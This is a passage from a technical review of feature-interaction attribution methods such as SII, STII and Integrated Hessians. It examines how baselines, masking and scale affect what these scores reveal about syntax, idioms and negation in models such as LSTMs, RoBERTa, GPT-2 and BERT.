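The baseline turned out to matter as much as the index. Take the string "([])" and remove the first bracket.

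A *static* baseline always inserts the same thing, which can be a vector of zeros that corresponds to no symbol, or a symbol chosen by a fixed rule. For brackets, Jumelet and Zuidema swapped the type, so that "(" becomes "[" and ")" becomes "]". They also averaged the scores over many static baselines, each a whole string from the data.

An *interventional* baseline draws a replacement at random, regardless of the remaining symbols, so any of the four brackets could fill the gap. When several symbols are missing, it can draw each replacement separately or take them all from one real string. Replacements from one string fit each other but may not fit the remaining symbols.

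An *observational* baseline draws only replacements that fit the remaining text. For example, only "(" can come before "[])" in a well-formed string. This keeps the input realistic, but it makes the score depend on the data as well as the model, which is why "Monty" and "Python" interacted in a purely additive model. Some researchers therefore reject this baseline on causal grounds, arguing that removing a feature should break its connection with the others.

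### Results on the artificial languages

The test included *Group Ablation*, which scores a pair by how much the output falls when both symbols are missing. This score measures a joint effect rather than a second difference, so it would be non-zero even in a purely additive model. The Archipelago scores come from ArchAttribute, which also measures a group's whole effect.

On the identity rule, the right baseline made nearly every method perfect, and the wrong one could push the same method below chance.

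| Method | Zero vector | Well-formed strings | Corrupted strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| STII | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Group Ablation | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The plain Hessian, which needs no baseline, scored 0.93 here. On brackets it fell to 0.413.

Brackets are harder because every symbol has a partner that may be several places away. A dash marks a combination that Jumelet and Zuidema did not run.

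| Method | Zero vector | Swapped brackets | Drawn singly | Drawn together | Drawn to fit the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SII | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.876 | 0.923 | 0.989 |
| STII | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.881 | 0.952 | 0.991 |
| Group Ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.822 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | – | – | – |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | – | – | – |

SII barely beats chance with a zero vector as the baseline, but it finds every partner in the same network when the baseline uses swapped brackets. The low score therefore comes from the choice of baseline rather than from the network failing to learn the pairing. Archipelago's highest score is 0.554, with whole corrupted strings as baselines. Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians consistently fail, which is a little harsh, since both scored perfectly on the identity rule with one of the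 baselines.

Swapped brackets work so well because each swap changes only the bracket's type. Suppose an ideal network outputs 1 for well-formed strings and 0 for all others. Swapping only the first bracket of "([])" gives "[[])", which is malformed, but swapping its partner as well gives "[[]]", which is well-formed. The second difference for the outer pair is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 when neither or both of the inner brackets are swapped, and 0 when only one is. SII averages this to 4/3. For two brackets from different pairs, the second difference is +1 in two contexts and −1 in the other two, and SII is only 1/3.

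The same example shows a problem with the Group Ablation results. Removing both outer brackets leaves a well-formed string, so the output doesn't fall and the true pair gets the lowest score rather than the highest. The published result of 1.000 suggests that the experiment ranked these scores in the opposite direction to the printed formula.

Perfect accuracy also does not require learning the grammar. Changing a single bracket always leaves unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets of some type, so a network could reach 100% by counting brackets and ignoring how they nest. The interaction scores rule this out. In "()()", a pure counter would react in the same way to both closing brackets, so the first "(" would have tied scores for them and the ARR could not reach 1.000. The LSTM must therefore have learned something about nesting.

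The observational result is harder to interpret. If every replacement came from a well-formed string that fits the remaining brackets, every completed string would be well-formed. An ideal network would then always output 1, so all interactions would be zero. An ARR of 0.989 is possible only if the replacements sometimes came from corrupted strings, or if the network's output varies among the strings it accepts. It is unclear from the paper's description which is the case.

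Palindromes are a useful extra check because a symbol's partner may be next to it or at the other end of the string. On the identity rule, the linked symbols are neighbours, so a method that ranked symbols only by nearness would be almost perfect. On palindromes, the zero-vector baseline again did badly, scoring 0.472 for both SII and STII. The best baseline differed even between two small artificial languages. Averaging over well-formed strings did best on palindromes, scoring 1.000 for SII and 0.999 for STII, while swapping in other symbols by a fixed rule, which did best on brackets, scored 0.933 and 0.921.

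### Masked text outside the training data

The zero vector probably fails because the network never saw one in training, which makes it an *out-of-distribution* input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give a simple example in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, using a sentiment dictionary, and then explains its predictions by replacing each word with a mask token. Every explanation depends on the model's output for a lone mask token. The dictionary has no such entry, so that output depends on arbitrary factors such as the network's random initialisation.

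The output did change when the mask went in, and Hase and colleagues don't dispute that. They object that people expect an explanation to show what the model has learned from data, and this one partly shows something else.

Interaction scores use more of these inputs than single-word scores do. Suppose masking m words shifts the log-odds by an amount b(m), whatever the words are. If m other words are already missing, the second difference for every pair picks up an extra

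$$b(m) - 2\,b(m+1) + b(m+2)$$

If each mask shifts the log-odds by the same amount, the shifts cancel in the interaction score. But if one mask lowers the log-odds by 0.1 and two lower it by 0.5, every pair gets a false interaction of 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 when the rest of the sentence is unmasked. The ranking of pairs in that context doesn't change, so a test like the ARR would not detect the error. The signs and sizes could still be wrong, and negation studies depend on both.

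Such shifts occur in recent models. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) call them *missingness bias* in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, and measure how much the mix of predicted classes changes when features are removed at random. Their tests included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 language model, on medical exam questions with words replaced by the string "UNKWORDS". The bias was strongly related to the share of features removed.

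Their remedy corrects the model's outputs without changing the model. They train a small linear layer to map the output for an input with missing features to the prediction for the intact input, ideally with a separate layer for each share of missing features. They tested it with single-feature methods, and it may not carry over to interactions. In a ten-word sentence, each masked word raises the missing share by 10 percentage points, so the four outputs in a second difference would pass through three different layers. Any mismatch between those layers would look like an interaction.

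Hase and colleagues prefer to train the model on incomplete text. For every training example, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. This lowered test accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. They found this approach far more effective than looking for a better replacement token. But it produces a new model, so it doesn't help explain one already in use.

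The disagreement over masking is still open for large language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if its scores predict what happens when parts of the input are removed, and if the model's training covered inputs with those parts removed. The second condition makes mask tokens doubtful even for BERT, which learned to fill in masks but with only about 15% of tokens selected for prediction at a time. They are more doubtful for a model that learned only to continue ordinary text. Yet *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), which masks words in prompts to large language models, claims that replacing "green" with a mask token in "He is a green hand" introduces no out-of-distribution artefacts. This is an assumption about the model that needs to be tested.

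Another option is to replace words with generated text that reads naturally. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) used such replacements to compare single-feature methods on autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it. Results were consistent across text generators, but not across other ways of replacing tokens. However, a natural replacement has its own meaning. If "very" replaces "not" in "not good", the score compares negation with emphasis, not with the absence of negation.

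### RoBERTa and dependency trees

Jumelet and Zuidema then tried their test on English, using a RoBERTa model trained on the CoLA dataset to judge whether a sentence is linguistically acceptable. Nobody knows which structure such a model relies on, so they compared the scores with a *dependency tree*, which links each word to its parent, the word it depends on. In "I mixed the sugar into the butter", the parent of the first "the" is "sugar", and the parent of "sugar" is "mixed". A standard parser produced the trees, and the ARR now measured how highly each word's interaction with its parent ranked.

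To compute SII and STII exactly, they kept only sentences of up to 14 tokens with no words split by the tokeniser, which left about 60% of one validation set. One of their reported correlations implies a sample of roughly 220 sentences.

| Baseline | SII | STII | Group Ablation | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.746 | 0.741 | 0.702 | 0.577 |
| Padding token | 0.668 | 0.708 | 0.757 | 0.516 |
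| Words drawn singly | 0.714 | 0.704 | 0.518 | – |
| Words drawn together | 0.696 | 0.658 | 0.491 | – |

The best scores are near 0.75, well above chance, but the baselines rank differently than they did on the artificial languages. The zero vector, which did badly on brackets and palindromes, is now the best choice for SII, STII and Integrated Hessians. Drawing the missing words together worked well on those languages but is the worst or second-worst choice here. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that zeros are closer to a neutral value among RoBERTa's embeddings. They did not try an observational baseline, which would have needed a second language model to propose words that fit.

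These numbers are weaker evidence of grammar than they look. The highest score belongs to Group Ablation, which doesn't isolate interaction. A baseline of 0.5 is also too low, because a word's parent tends to be close by. Jumelet and Zuidema give the sentence about sugar and butter as an example of a high ARR, at 0.93. Ranking words purely by nearness, without using the model, would score about 0.72 on that sentence, if "into" depends on "mixed" and ties count half. Nearness alone might therefore explain much of an average of 0.75.

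The match was also worse in longer sentences. For Group Ablation with a padding token, the correlation between sentence length and ARR was −0.38 among sentences of 14 tokens or fewer. This decline looks real, because the ARR divides by the number of words, and random scores would give about 0.5 at any length. Jumelet and Zuidema find the decline unsurprising because a longer sentence has more words that could outrank the parent, but the division already adjusts for that.

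Jumelet and Zuidema use the term *Attribution Generalisation problem* for the wider difficulty that a method that is faithful on a small artificial task may not be faithful on natural language. Their own results could mean that the artificial tests are a poor guide to English, or that the tests are a good guide and RoBERTa uses dependency structure less than expected. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the only evidence about RoBERTa's structure comes from the methods being tested.

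Jumelet's doctoral thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), offers a possible way to connect the two settings. He derived a grammar with 2.5 million rules from 500,000 parsed sentences, used it to generate 7.5 million artificial sentences that resemble English, and trained small transformers on them. The natural next step would be to check interaction scores against this known grammar, which he leaves to future work. He also wonders whether feature interactions were the best tool for finding hierarchical structure, since methods that examine a model's components directly may have less trouble with faithfulness.

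### Distance, syntax and idioms in GPT-2 and BERT

If interaction scores can reflect nearness rather than grammar, a fair test has to compare pairs that are equally far apart. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for BERT and for GPT-2, an autoregressive model from 2019. The output was the prediction of the next token for GPT-2 and of a masked token for BERT, since neither model was trained as a classifier. The inputs were Wikipedia text cut to 20 tokens each.

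Such a prediction is a list of probabilities, one for each token in the vocabulary. Singhvi and colleagues compute a second difference for every entry, take the length of the resulting vector, and divide by the length of the original prediction:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{\lVert p - p_{\setminus i} - p_{\setminus j} + p_{\setminus ij} \rVert_2}{\lVert p \rVert_2}$$

Here p is the prediction with no tokens removed, and the subscripts show which tokens are missing. The score has no sign, so it rises whether two words together make "bucket" more or less likely than expected. It can show that a pair interacts, but not whether one word reverses or reinforces the other. Random errors also push the score upwards, since a vector's length can't be negative.

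Singhvi and colleagues sample random orderings of the tokens and average over the contexts these produce. They call the result STII, but their formulas don't fully define the index. As printed, they multiply each context's term by the number of contexts of that size, whereas a Shapley-type average would divide by that number. It is safer to read the score as an average second difference with uncertain weighting.

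In both models, interactions fell steadily as the two tokens moved apart, and also fell as the pair moved away from the predicted token. Singhvi and colleagues infer that the models treat distant context more like a *bag of words*, a collection whose order and grouping hardly matter.

To separate syntax from distance, they grouped the pairs by both of these distances. Within each group, they correlated the interaction score with *syntactic distance*, the number of links between two tokens in the dependency tree. A negative correlation means that syntactically close tokens interact more. In GPT-2, the correlation was statistically significant in 15 groups and negative in all of them. In BERT, it was significant in 10 groups, negative in five and positive in the other five.

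In an earlier version of the study, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) reported the opposite, that BERT follows syntax more closely than GPT-2.

| | 2024 preprint | 2025 conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| Longest input | 50 tokens | 20 tokens |
| GPT-2 | Negative correlations, but weaker than BERT's | 15 negative correlations, −0.05 to −0.09 |
| BERT | Negative correlations, strongest for distant pairs | Mixed signs, −0.09 to +0.04 |
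| More syntactic model | BERT | GPT-2 |

One difference between the versions is input length, which may or may not explain the reversal. The later version should take precedence because it was peer reviewed, and its result also agrees with earlier work on autoregressive LSTMs. Still, each version gave a reason why the model that came out ahead should be more syntactic, and a finding that reversed between drafts needs independent replication.

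The effect is also tiny. A correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks, although the conference paper describes the correlation as strong. With enough pairs, even a very weak relationship becomes statistically significant. GPT-2's interactions do seem to be related to syntax, but too weakly for anyone to infer a sentence's structure from them.

The idiom result is more convincing. Singhvi and colleagues used an automatic tagger to find multiword expressions and label them strong or weak. In *strong* expressions, such as "close call", the words lose their usual meanings. In *weak* ones, such as "near miss", the words often appear together but keep their meanings. At equal distances, tokens in the same expression interacted more than the average pair in both models, and strong expressions scored higher than weak ones. If the scores reflected only that certain words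 often occur together, they should be similar for both kinds.

Memorised wording may still explain some of the idiom effect. The effect was largest when the predicted token was close by, and "kick the" helps a model predict "bucket" whether or not it treats the idiom's meaning as a unit. This finding also changed between versions, though less drastically. In the preprint, GPT-2 showed the effect mainly at longer distances.

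Evidence from inside the models also supports the idiom result. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) traced which components of a transformer help process idioms. It found attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that were active across many different idioms, and stronger attention between the tokens of an idiom. Attention is different from interaction, so this evidence does not confirm the scores themselves.

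Singhvi and colleagues also tested a speech recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, on about 20 minutes of recordings. Phoneticians know that neighbouring consonants shape the sound of a vowel, while consonants are easier to identify in isolation. As expected, adjacent stretches of sound interacted more where a consonant met a vowel than where two consonants met.

### Larger models

Singhvi and colleagues warn that their specific results may not apply to current models, which are far larger than GPT-2 and BERT. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated either their study or Jumelet and Zuidema's on a large language model. Sampling methods such as ProxySPEX have greatly reduced the computation required, so that is no longer a good reason to avoid such a study, at least for short sentences. It is harder to choose a baseline for a model that was never trained on inputs with missing words.

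A larger study would also need to check whether the structure it finds affects what the model does. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) examined 32 openly available transformers by *probing*, which means training a simple classifier to read syntax from a model's internal activations. The classifier's accuracy did not predict how well the models handled sentences that test grammar. Computing interaction scores from the model's output reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In RoBERTa, the correlation between how well the scores matched a sentence's dependency tree and the model's judgement of the sentence's acceptability was only 0.14.

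## What do interaction scores show about negation?

Negation is a good test for sentiment classifiers because we can predict how "not" should interact with a sentiment word.

### Reversal and shift

Suppose a word changes the log-odds of positive sentiment by *a* when "not" is absent. A model could handle negation in at least two simple ways. One is *reversal*, where the word contributes −λ*a* when "not" is present, and λ is the share of its strength that it keeps. Another is *shift*, where "not" moves the word's contribution a fixed distance *c* towards the opposite pole, so a positive word contributes *a* − *c* and a negative word contributes *a* + *c*.

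Let n be the effect of "not" on its own, and measure every output from the output with both words missing. Reversal then gives

$$(n - \lambda a) - n - a = -(1+\lambda)\,a$$

For a positive word, shift gives

$$(n + a - c) - n - a = -c$$

which does not depend on a. For a negative word, the result is +c. In both cases n cancels, and the interaction has the opposite sign to the word's own effect. The table uses invented numbers, with λ = 0.5 and c = 3.

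| Word | Own effect | After "not", reversal | Interaction | After "not", shift | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | −3 |
| excellent | 4 | −2 | −6 | 1 | −3 |
| bad | −2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| dreadful | −4 | 2 | 6 | −1 | 3 |

A single pair of words, such as "good" and "bad", isn't enough to distinguish the two rules, because for any λ, some value of c gives the same result. Distinguishing them requires many words of different strengths. If one plots the size of the interaction against the size of a, reversal gives a line through the origin with slope 1 + λ, and shift gives a flat line at height c. Real models may well do something in between. English itself seems closer to a shift for strong words, since "not excellent" is at most mildly negative.

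This comparison can mislead because the output for the word without "not" is added when calculating a and subtracted when calculating the interaction. If a classifier overreacts to "excellent" when most of the sentence is masked, a rises and the interaction falls by the same amount. This tilts the points towards the reversal line even if "not" only shifts the model's output. Measuring a in different sentences from those used for the interaction reduces the problem.

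Interaction scores also depend on whether the output is measured in log-odds or probabilities. Suppose a model reverses words completely (λ = 1) and "not" has no effect of its own. For words with effects of 2 and 4 in log-odds, the interactions are −4 and −8 in log-odds but −0.76 and −0.96 in probabilities, because the weaker word already moves the probability most of the way to its limit. A pure reversal therefore looks much like a shift when the value function is a probability, as it is in several of the studies below.

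### Other reasons for the same sign

The derivation runs from negation to the score. Going from the score back to negation is much less safe, as these invented pairs show.

| Pair | First word alone | Second word alone | Both | Interaction | Second word's effect after the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent, superb | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| fairly, good | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| not, good | −0.5 | 2 | −1.5 | −3 | −1 |

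All three interactions are negative, but only "not" reverses the word that follows it. "Excellent" makes "superb" largely redundant, and "fairly" weakens "good". The last column shows the output for both words minus the output for the first. Only the reversal changes the sign of the second word's effect, here from 2 to −1.

The separate effects and the joint output are therefore as important as the interaction. They are hard to recover from averaged scores, because a Shapley value contains half of every pairwise interaction, so it is better to publish the four outputs.

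A change of sign still can't show which word modifies the other. It happens to work for "not good", because "not" lowers the output and adding "good" lowers it further instead of reversing the effect. But in the earlier "not bad" example, the effect of "bad" goes from −2 to +2 when "not" is present, and the effect of "not" goes from −0.5 to +3.5 when "bad" is present. Both effects change sign, so this evidence alone supports "bad" negating "not" as much as the reverse.

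*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) describes what a reader sees without this comparison. Deleting "interesting" from a sentence containing "not interesting" makes the sentence less negative, so the deletion method marks "interesting" as a negative word. This score correctly measures −λa, the word's effect after "not", and misleads only a reader who takes it for a, the word's effect without "not".

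Positive interactions are ambiguous in the same way. Janizek and colleagues found one between "painfully" and "funny" in DistilBERT, where "painfully" had a negative score of its own. The interaction opposes the effect of "painfully", as the derivation predicts for a negated word, but "painfully" is an intensifier here and nothing in the phrase is negated.

### Single sentences

Most of the published evidence on negation consists of individual examples.

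| Text | Model and verdict | Method | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "this movie was not bad" | DistilBERT: positive, 98.2% | Integrated Hessians (2020) | Positive interaction between "not" and "bad" |
| "this movie was not bad" | Convolutional network: negative, 97.6% | Integrated Hessians (2020) | Mostly negative interactions, such as "movie" with "not" and "movie" with "bad" |
| A positive review containing "not a bad" | BERT: positive; LSTM: negative | HEDGE (2020) | BERT's tree keeps the phrase together, the LSTM's does not |
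| A positive review containing "never fails" | BERT: positive; LSTM: negative | HEDGE (2020) | BERT combines the two words, the LSTM does not |
| A negative review containing "not" and "funny" | Unnamed classifier: negative | SII (2023) | The pair raises the probability of "negative" |
| "you might not buy the ideas" | BERT: negative | SII (2023) | −0.036 for "not" and "buy" |
| "Her acting never fails to impress" | Unnamed classifier: positive | SPEX (2025) | A joint effect of "never" and "fails" |

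For "this movie was not bad", DistilBERT shows a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", which is evidence that the model doesn't simply score "not" as positive everywhere. Janizek and colleagues conclude that the convolutional network, which combines short runs of neighbouring words, fails to fully capture the pattern. It may still have a weak interaction between the two words, but the paper's text gives no score for the pair in either model.

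One sentence can't show whether this difference comes from the transformer architecture or from DistilBERT's earlier training. DistilBERT had learned from a large amount of text before Janizek and colleagues trained it on film reviews, while the convolutional network started from nothing. On held-out reviews, DistilBERT's accuracy was 91% and the convolutional network's was 82%.

A partly learned negation can produce the same HEDGE tree as a completely missed one. This weakens Chen and colleagues' interpretation of the LSTM's trees as evidence that the model misses the interactions between "not" and "bad" and between "never" and "fails". HEDGE calculates interactions towards the label that the model predicts, and it cuts the text where the interaction is lowest. The LSTM predicted "negative" for both reviews. If "not" weakened "bad" without overturning it, the interaction towards "negative"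 would be below zero, and HEDGE would tend to cut between the two words early. BERT predicted "positive", so a working negation has a positive interaction there, which keeps the phrase together. A fair comparison of the two models would require computing the interaction towards the same label in both.

*SPEX* reports that masking "never" in "Her acting never fails to impress" turns the classifier's score from positive to negative, so the classification depends on that word. Single-word methods gave both "never" and "fails" positive scores. A heat map of those scores would mark "fails" as praise without showing that this depends on "never". The sentence has only six words, so 64 model calls would be enough to compute every interaction exactly.

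Sikdar and colleagues claim that Integrated Directional Gradients captures negation, but they base this on scores for phrases, not for interactions. According to the survey *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the method scores a group by integrating gradients for the group along a path from the baseline and then adding up the "dividends" of all the group's subsets. The score for "not bad" therefore includes what "not" and "bad" contribute separately, so it can be positive without any interaction, as can Archipelago's phrase scores.

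### "You might not buy the ideas"

Lu and colleagues published the most detailed scores for a negated sentence, a full matrix of pairwise interactions for "you might not buy the ideas". BERT labels the sentence negative, and the value function is the probability of that label. If "buy" counts as mildly positive, it should lower that probability on its own, and "not" should reverse the effect, giving a positive interaction between the two words. The SII score for the pair is instead negative, at −0.036.

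It is also not the strongest score in the sentence. "Might" and "the" get −0.052 and "buy" and "the" get −0.045, although neither pair is part of the negation. Lu and colleagues treat this as a failure of SII and prefer their own index, which is positive for "not" and "buy". They also say that people tend to give more importance to this pair. The scores for all pairs that contain "not" seem to weaken their case. The last column averages the two published estimates because the exact values of their index are the same in both directions.

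| Partner of "not" | SII | Lu and colleagues' index, average of both directions |
|---|---|---|
| you | −0.007 | 0.094 |
| might | −0.015 | 0.030 |
| buy | −0.036 | 0.060 |
| the | −0.005 | 0.104 |
| ideas | −0.028 | 0.093 |

SII ranks "buy" first by size among the words paired with "not", and "ideas" second. Lu and colleagues' index ranks "buy" fourth out of five, behind "the". Their index gives "buy" the expected sign, but it gives every other word the same sign, so the sign doesn't identify the negated word.

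Sampling error may account for some of this. The two published estimates for "not" and "buy", 0.081 and 0.039, should be equal, but the gap between them is larger than the SII score itself. The SII estimates used 1,000 samples per pair. If the second differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 across samples, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.01, so the difference between −0.036 and −0.052 could be due to chance.

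The sign of the SII score is harder to dismiss, but it has several possible explanations. BERT may not treat "buy" as a positive word, since in this sentence it means "believe". "Not" and "buy" may also each push the prediction towards "negative", with overlapping effects. The probability scale could also produce the wrong sign. Suppose the probability of "negative" is 5% with neither word, 1% with "buy", 95% with "not" and 85% with both. The interaction is then 0.85 − 0.95 − 0.01 + 0.05 = −0.06, but in log-odds it is about +0.44. "Buy" has almost no room to lower a probability of 5%, so its effect looks bigger with "not" than without it. The paper does not report the four outputs behind each score, which would show which explanation is right.

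The same thing happens in the paper's other matrix, for "a waste of good performance". "Waste" should reverse "good", but the SII score for the pair is −0.026 towards "negative". The strongest SII score in that sentence is 0.102, for "a" and "waste". Two sentences are too few to conclude that SII handles negation badly, particularly as its score for "not" and "funny" had the expected sign. But they do show that a published score can contradict a simple prediction without anyone being able to explain why.

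### A test across many phrases

The oldest and best evidence that a model has learned negation as a general pattern comes from Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018). In *Beyond Word Importance*, they trained an LSTM on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which divides each sentence into nested phrases and gives each phrase a human sentiment label. The LSTM reached 87.2% accuracy. They searched the training set for phrases of fewer than ten words with a negation word near the start of the first part and sentiment in the second, and used the human labels to sort these phrases into positive negations, such as "isn't a bad film", and negative ones, such as "isn't very interesting".

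For each phrase, they calculated

interaction = score(whole phrase) − score(negated part) − score(negation term)

The scores came from *contextual decomposition*, a method that tracks a phrase's contribution through the network step by step. The positive and negative negations formed clearly distinct groups. Both groups also lay near the edges of the distribution of all interactions in phrases of fewer than five words, so negation produced some of the LSTM's strongest interactions.

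This is much stronger evidence than any single sentence. An additive model's interactions are all zero, so they could not separate the groups. A model that reacted the same way to "not" next to any sentiment word would push both groups in the same direction. The LSTM's interaction instead depended on the sentiment of what followed "not", as both reversal and shift predict.

The paper plots the result but gives neither the number of phrases nor a statistic for the separation. Its value of 0.74 belongs to a different test, about long passages whose sentiment differs from that of the whole review. All the phrases came from text that the LSTM had trained on, so the test doesn't show how well the pattern holds in new reviews. It also doesn't settle the choice between reversal and shift. Murdoch and colleagues could have settled it by plotting the interactions against the scores of the negated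 parts, which they already had.

The measured interaction also differs from a second difference. An LSTM combines words by multiplying signals in its gates and by passing sums through nonlinear activation functions. Contextual decomposition credits a phrase only with products that don't involve other words. At an activation function, it averages the effect of adding the phrase when the rest of the input is present and when it is absent, which is a Shapley value for two players.

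Because of that averaging, the subtraction above can miss interaction within an activation function. If "not" and "bad" are the function's only input, their averaged effects add up to exactly the effect of the phrase, so the difference is zero however strongly they interact there. The score then includes only the interaction from the multiplications. The method can therefore understate negation, which makes the clear separation between the groups more impressive.

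Jin and colleagues criticise the same averaging for a different reason. It makes a word's score depend on the rest of the sentence, although the score is meant to measure the contribution of that word alone. For example, the activation function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If "bad" contributes −2 to its input, "bad" scores −0.96 when nothing else contributes and −0.60 when other words contribute +3. When the other word is "not", the score for "bad" already includes part of the negation before the subtraction.

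To solve this, they replace the neighbouring words with samples from a language model and average the phrase's effect. On the Stanford data, they compared several methods' phrase scores with human sentiment labels. For an LSTM, the correlation was 0.47 for contextual decomposition, 0.56 for their sampling method, and 0.56 for giving the model the phrase by itself. For BERT, the correlations were 0.31, 0.66 and 0.49. Contextual decomposition had the lowest correlation on both models, and its drop for BERT is a reason not to assume that the same tool would reproduce the 2018 result on a transformer. However, these correlations cover phrases of all kinds, and agreement with human labels tests plausibility.

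Murdoch and colleagues also applied their subtraction to *leave-one-out* scores, which record how much the output changes when a phrase is missing from the full input. They found more overlap between positive and negative negations around zero. Subtracting leave-one-out scores always gives the second difference in the full sentence with its sign flipped. In the "not bad" example, removing both words lowers the output by 1.5, removing "not" lowers it by 3.5, and removing "bad" lowers it by 2. The formula gives 1.5 − 3.5 − 2 = −4, but the interaction is +4. The flipped sign doesn't change the overlap between the groups, but anyone who uses the formula to decide whether a negation is positive or negative will get the answer backwards.

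A repeat on a newer classifier would be cheap. At four outputs per phrase, a thousand phrases would take 4,000 model calls.

### Scope

A model that has learned negation should also apply it to the right words. In "The plot was not clever but the acting was good", "not" should interact strongly with "clever" and hardly at all with "good". That pattern would prove little, though, because distance could also explain it. "Clever" is next to "not", "good" is six words away, and Singhvi and colleagues found that interactions in GPT-2 and BERT weaken with distance regardless of grammar.

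A better test sentence puts a word outside the scope of "not" closer to it than the word it negates, as in "I did not, despite the good reviews, find it clever." Here "good" is three words from "not" and "clever" is seven. A model that handles scope correctly should have a strong negative interaction between "not" and "clever" and one near zero between "not" and "good". A model that negates nearby words regardless of scope should show the opposite. "The film is not only good but moving" is a useful control, since "not" is close to "good" but doesn't negate it.

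The examples above don't test scope in this way. Murdoch and colleagues took the negated part from the treebank's division of the sentence, so they measured "not" only against the words it was supposed to affect. They compared these scores with interactions in general, not with those involving sentiment words just outside the scope.

Scope also makes some word pairs the wrong unit to score. In "isn't very interesting", the speaker denies "very interesting", but the film may still be somewhat interesting. A score for "not" and "interesting" averages over inputs with and without "very", which mean different things. Murdoch and colleagues avoid this by treating the whole negated phrase as one part. An analyst using SII or another index can do the same by merging "very" and "interesting" into one feature, if the scope is already known.

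### Negation without "not"

An interaction score can detect negation only when the negating element and what it negates are separate features. "Unfunny" is one word, so a word-level explanation gives it a single negative score and no interaction. If the tokeniser splits it into "un" and "funny", a token-level explanation can find an interaction between the pieces. Whether a study detects this kind of negation may therefore depend on how common the word was in the text used to build the tokeniser. The ending "n't" causes less trouble when it is a separate token, and Murdoch and colleagues included it in their list of negation words.

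Their list also contains "lacks", and verbs of this kind need more care than "not" because they are negative words themselves. If a model scores "lacks" at −3.5 and "charm" at +2 and just adds them, "lacks charm" gets −1.5, which is correctly negative without any interaction. If "flaws" scores −2, the same model gives "lacks flaws" −5.5, which is badly wrong. A study of "lacks" or "fails" therefore has to include negative words after the verb, where addition gives the wrong answer. "Never fails" is more informative because both words lean negative but the combination is praise.

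Murdoch and colleagues found what they describe as anecdotal evidence that the 2018 LSTM treated different forms of negation alike. Contextual decomposition produces a list of numbers for each interaction, and they looked for the interactions with the most similar lists. Those closest to "not bad" included "never dull", "never fails" and "without missing", although "without" was not on their list of negation words. They chose the phrases themselves.

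Ordinary nouns and phrases can reverse sentiment too. In an LSTM, Chen and colleagues found that "waste" turned "of good" negative. They also describe an error in which "bravura exercise" turned "in emptiness" positive and the LSTM classified a negative review as positive. In a restaurant-style review containing "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "used to be" as strongly negative and "my favorite" as strongly positive, while the other methods compared scored "favorite" as negative or neutral. Searching only for "not" will therefore miss many reversals.

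### A negated question for a large language model

None of the sentiment examples comes from a model known to be larger than BERT, and current language models are several orders of magnitude larger. The only example from a more recent model is the trolley puzzle in *SPEX*, which was not designed to test negation. In the puzzle, a runaway trolley is heading *away* from five people tied to the track, and pulling a lever would switch its direction. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, has to label the statement "You should not pull the lever" as true or false. The correct answer is "True", but the model answers "False" 92.1% of the time.

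SPEX finds a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". The paper suggests that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle, where the trolley is heading towards the people and the usual answer is to pull. But a model that understood the situation and overlooked "not" would also give the wrong answer, "False", because it would be judging the statement "You should pull the lever".

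| | "You should pull the lever" | "You should not pull the lever" |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley heading towards the people | True | False |
| Trolley heading away from them | False | True |

These answers have the same structure as "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad", so a model that gets all four right must combine the direction of the trolley with "not". This produces a large positive interaction between "away" and "not" in the log-odds of "True". The interaction is zero for a model that recalls the original puzzle and responds only to "not", and for a model that overlooks "not" and responds only to the direction.

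The interaction would therefore show that GPT-4o mini fails to combine the negation with the direction, and the separate effects of each would show why. If removing "not" changes the answer to "True", the model is using the negation but not the direction. If the answer stays "False", the model probably isn't using the negation. The four-word interaction that SPEX found is some evidence that the model is recalling the puzzle, because it includes the words that make the puzzle recognisable but leaves out the negation. Four prompts would test this directly.

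## What do interaction scores show about coreference?

Negation usually has its own word, such as "not", which an analyst can remove to see what changes. Coreference is a relation between two expressions, so it has no such word. Whether an interaction score can detect coreference depends on whether the pronoun is in the input or is the word the model has to predict.

### Predicting a pronoun and resolving one

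Suppose a language model is given "The father likes the woman, because" and we want to explain its log-odds of "he" over "she" as the next word. "Father" might raise the log-odds by 2 and "woman" might lower them by 2. Both are main effects. The pronoun is not in the input yet, so there is no pair of antecedent and pronoun to score. The prediction can't be right or wrong either, since the sentence can continue with either word.

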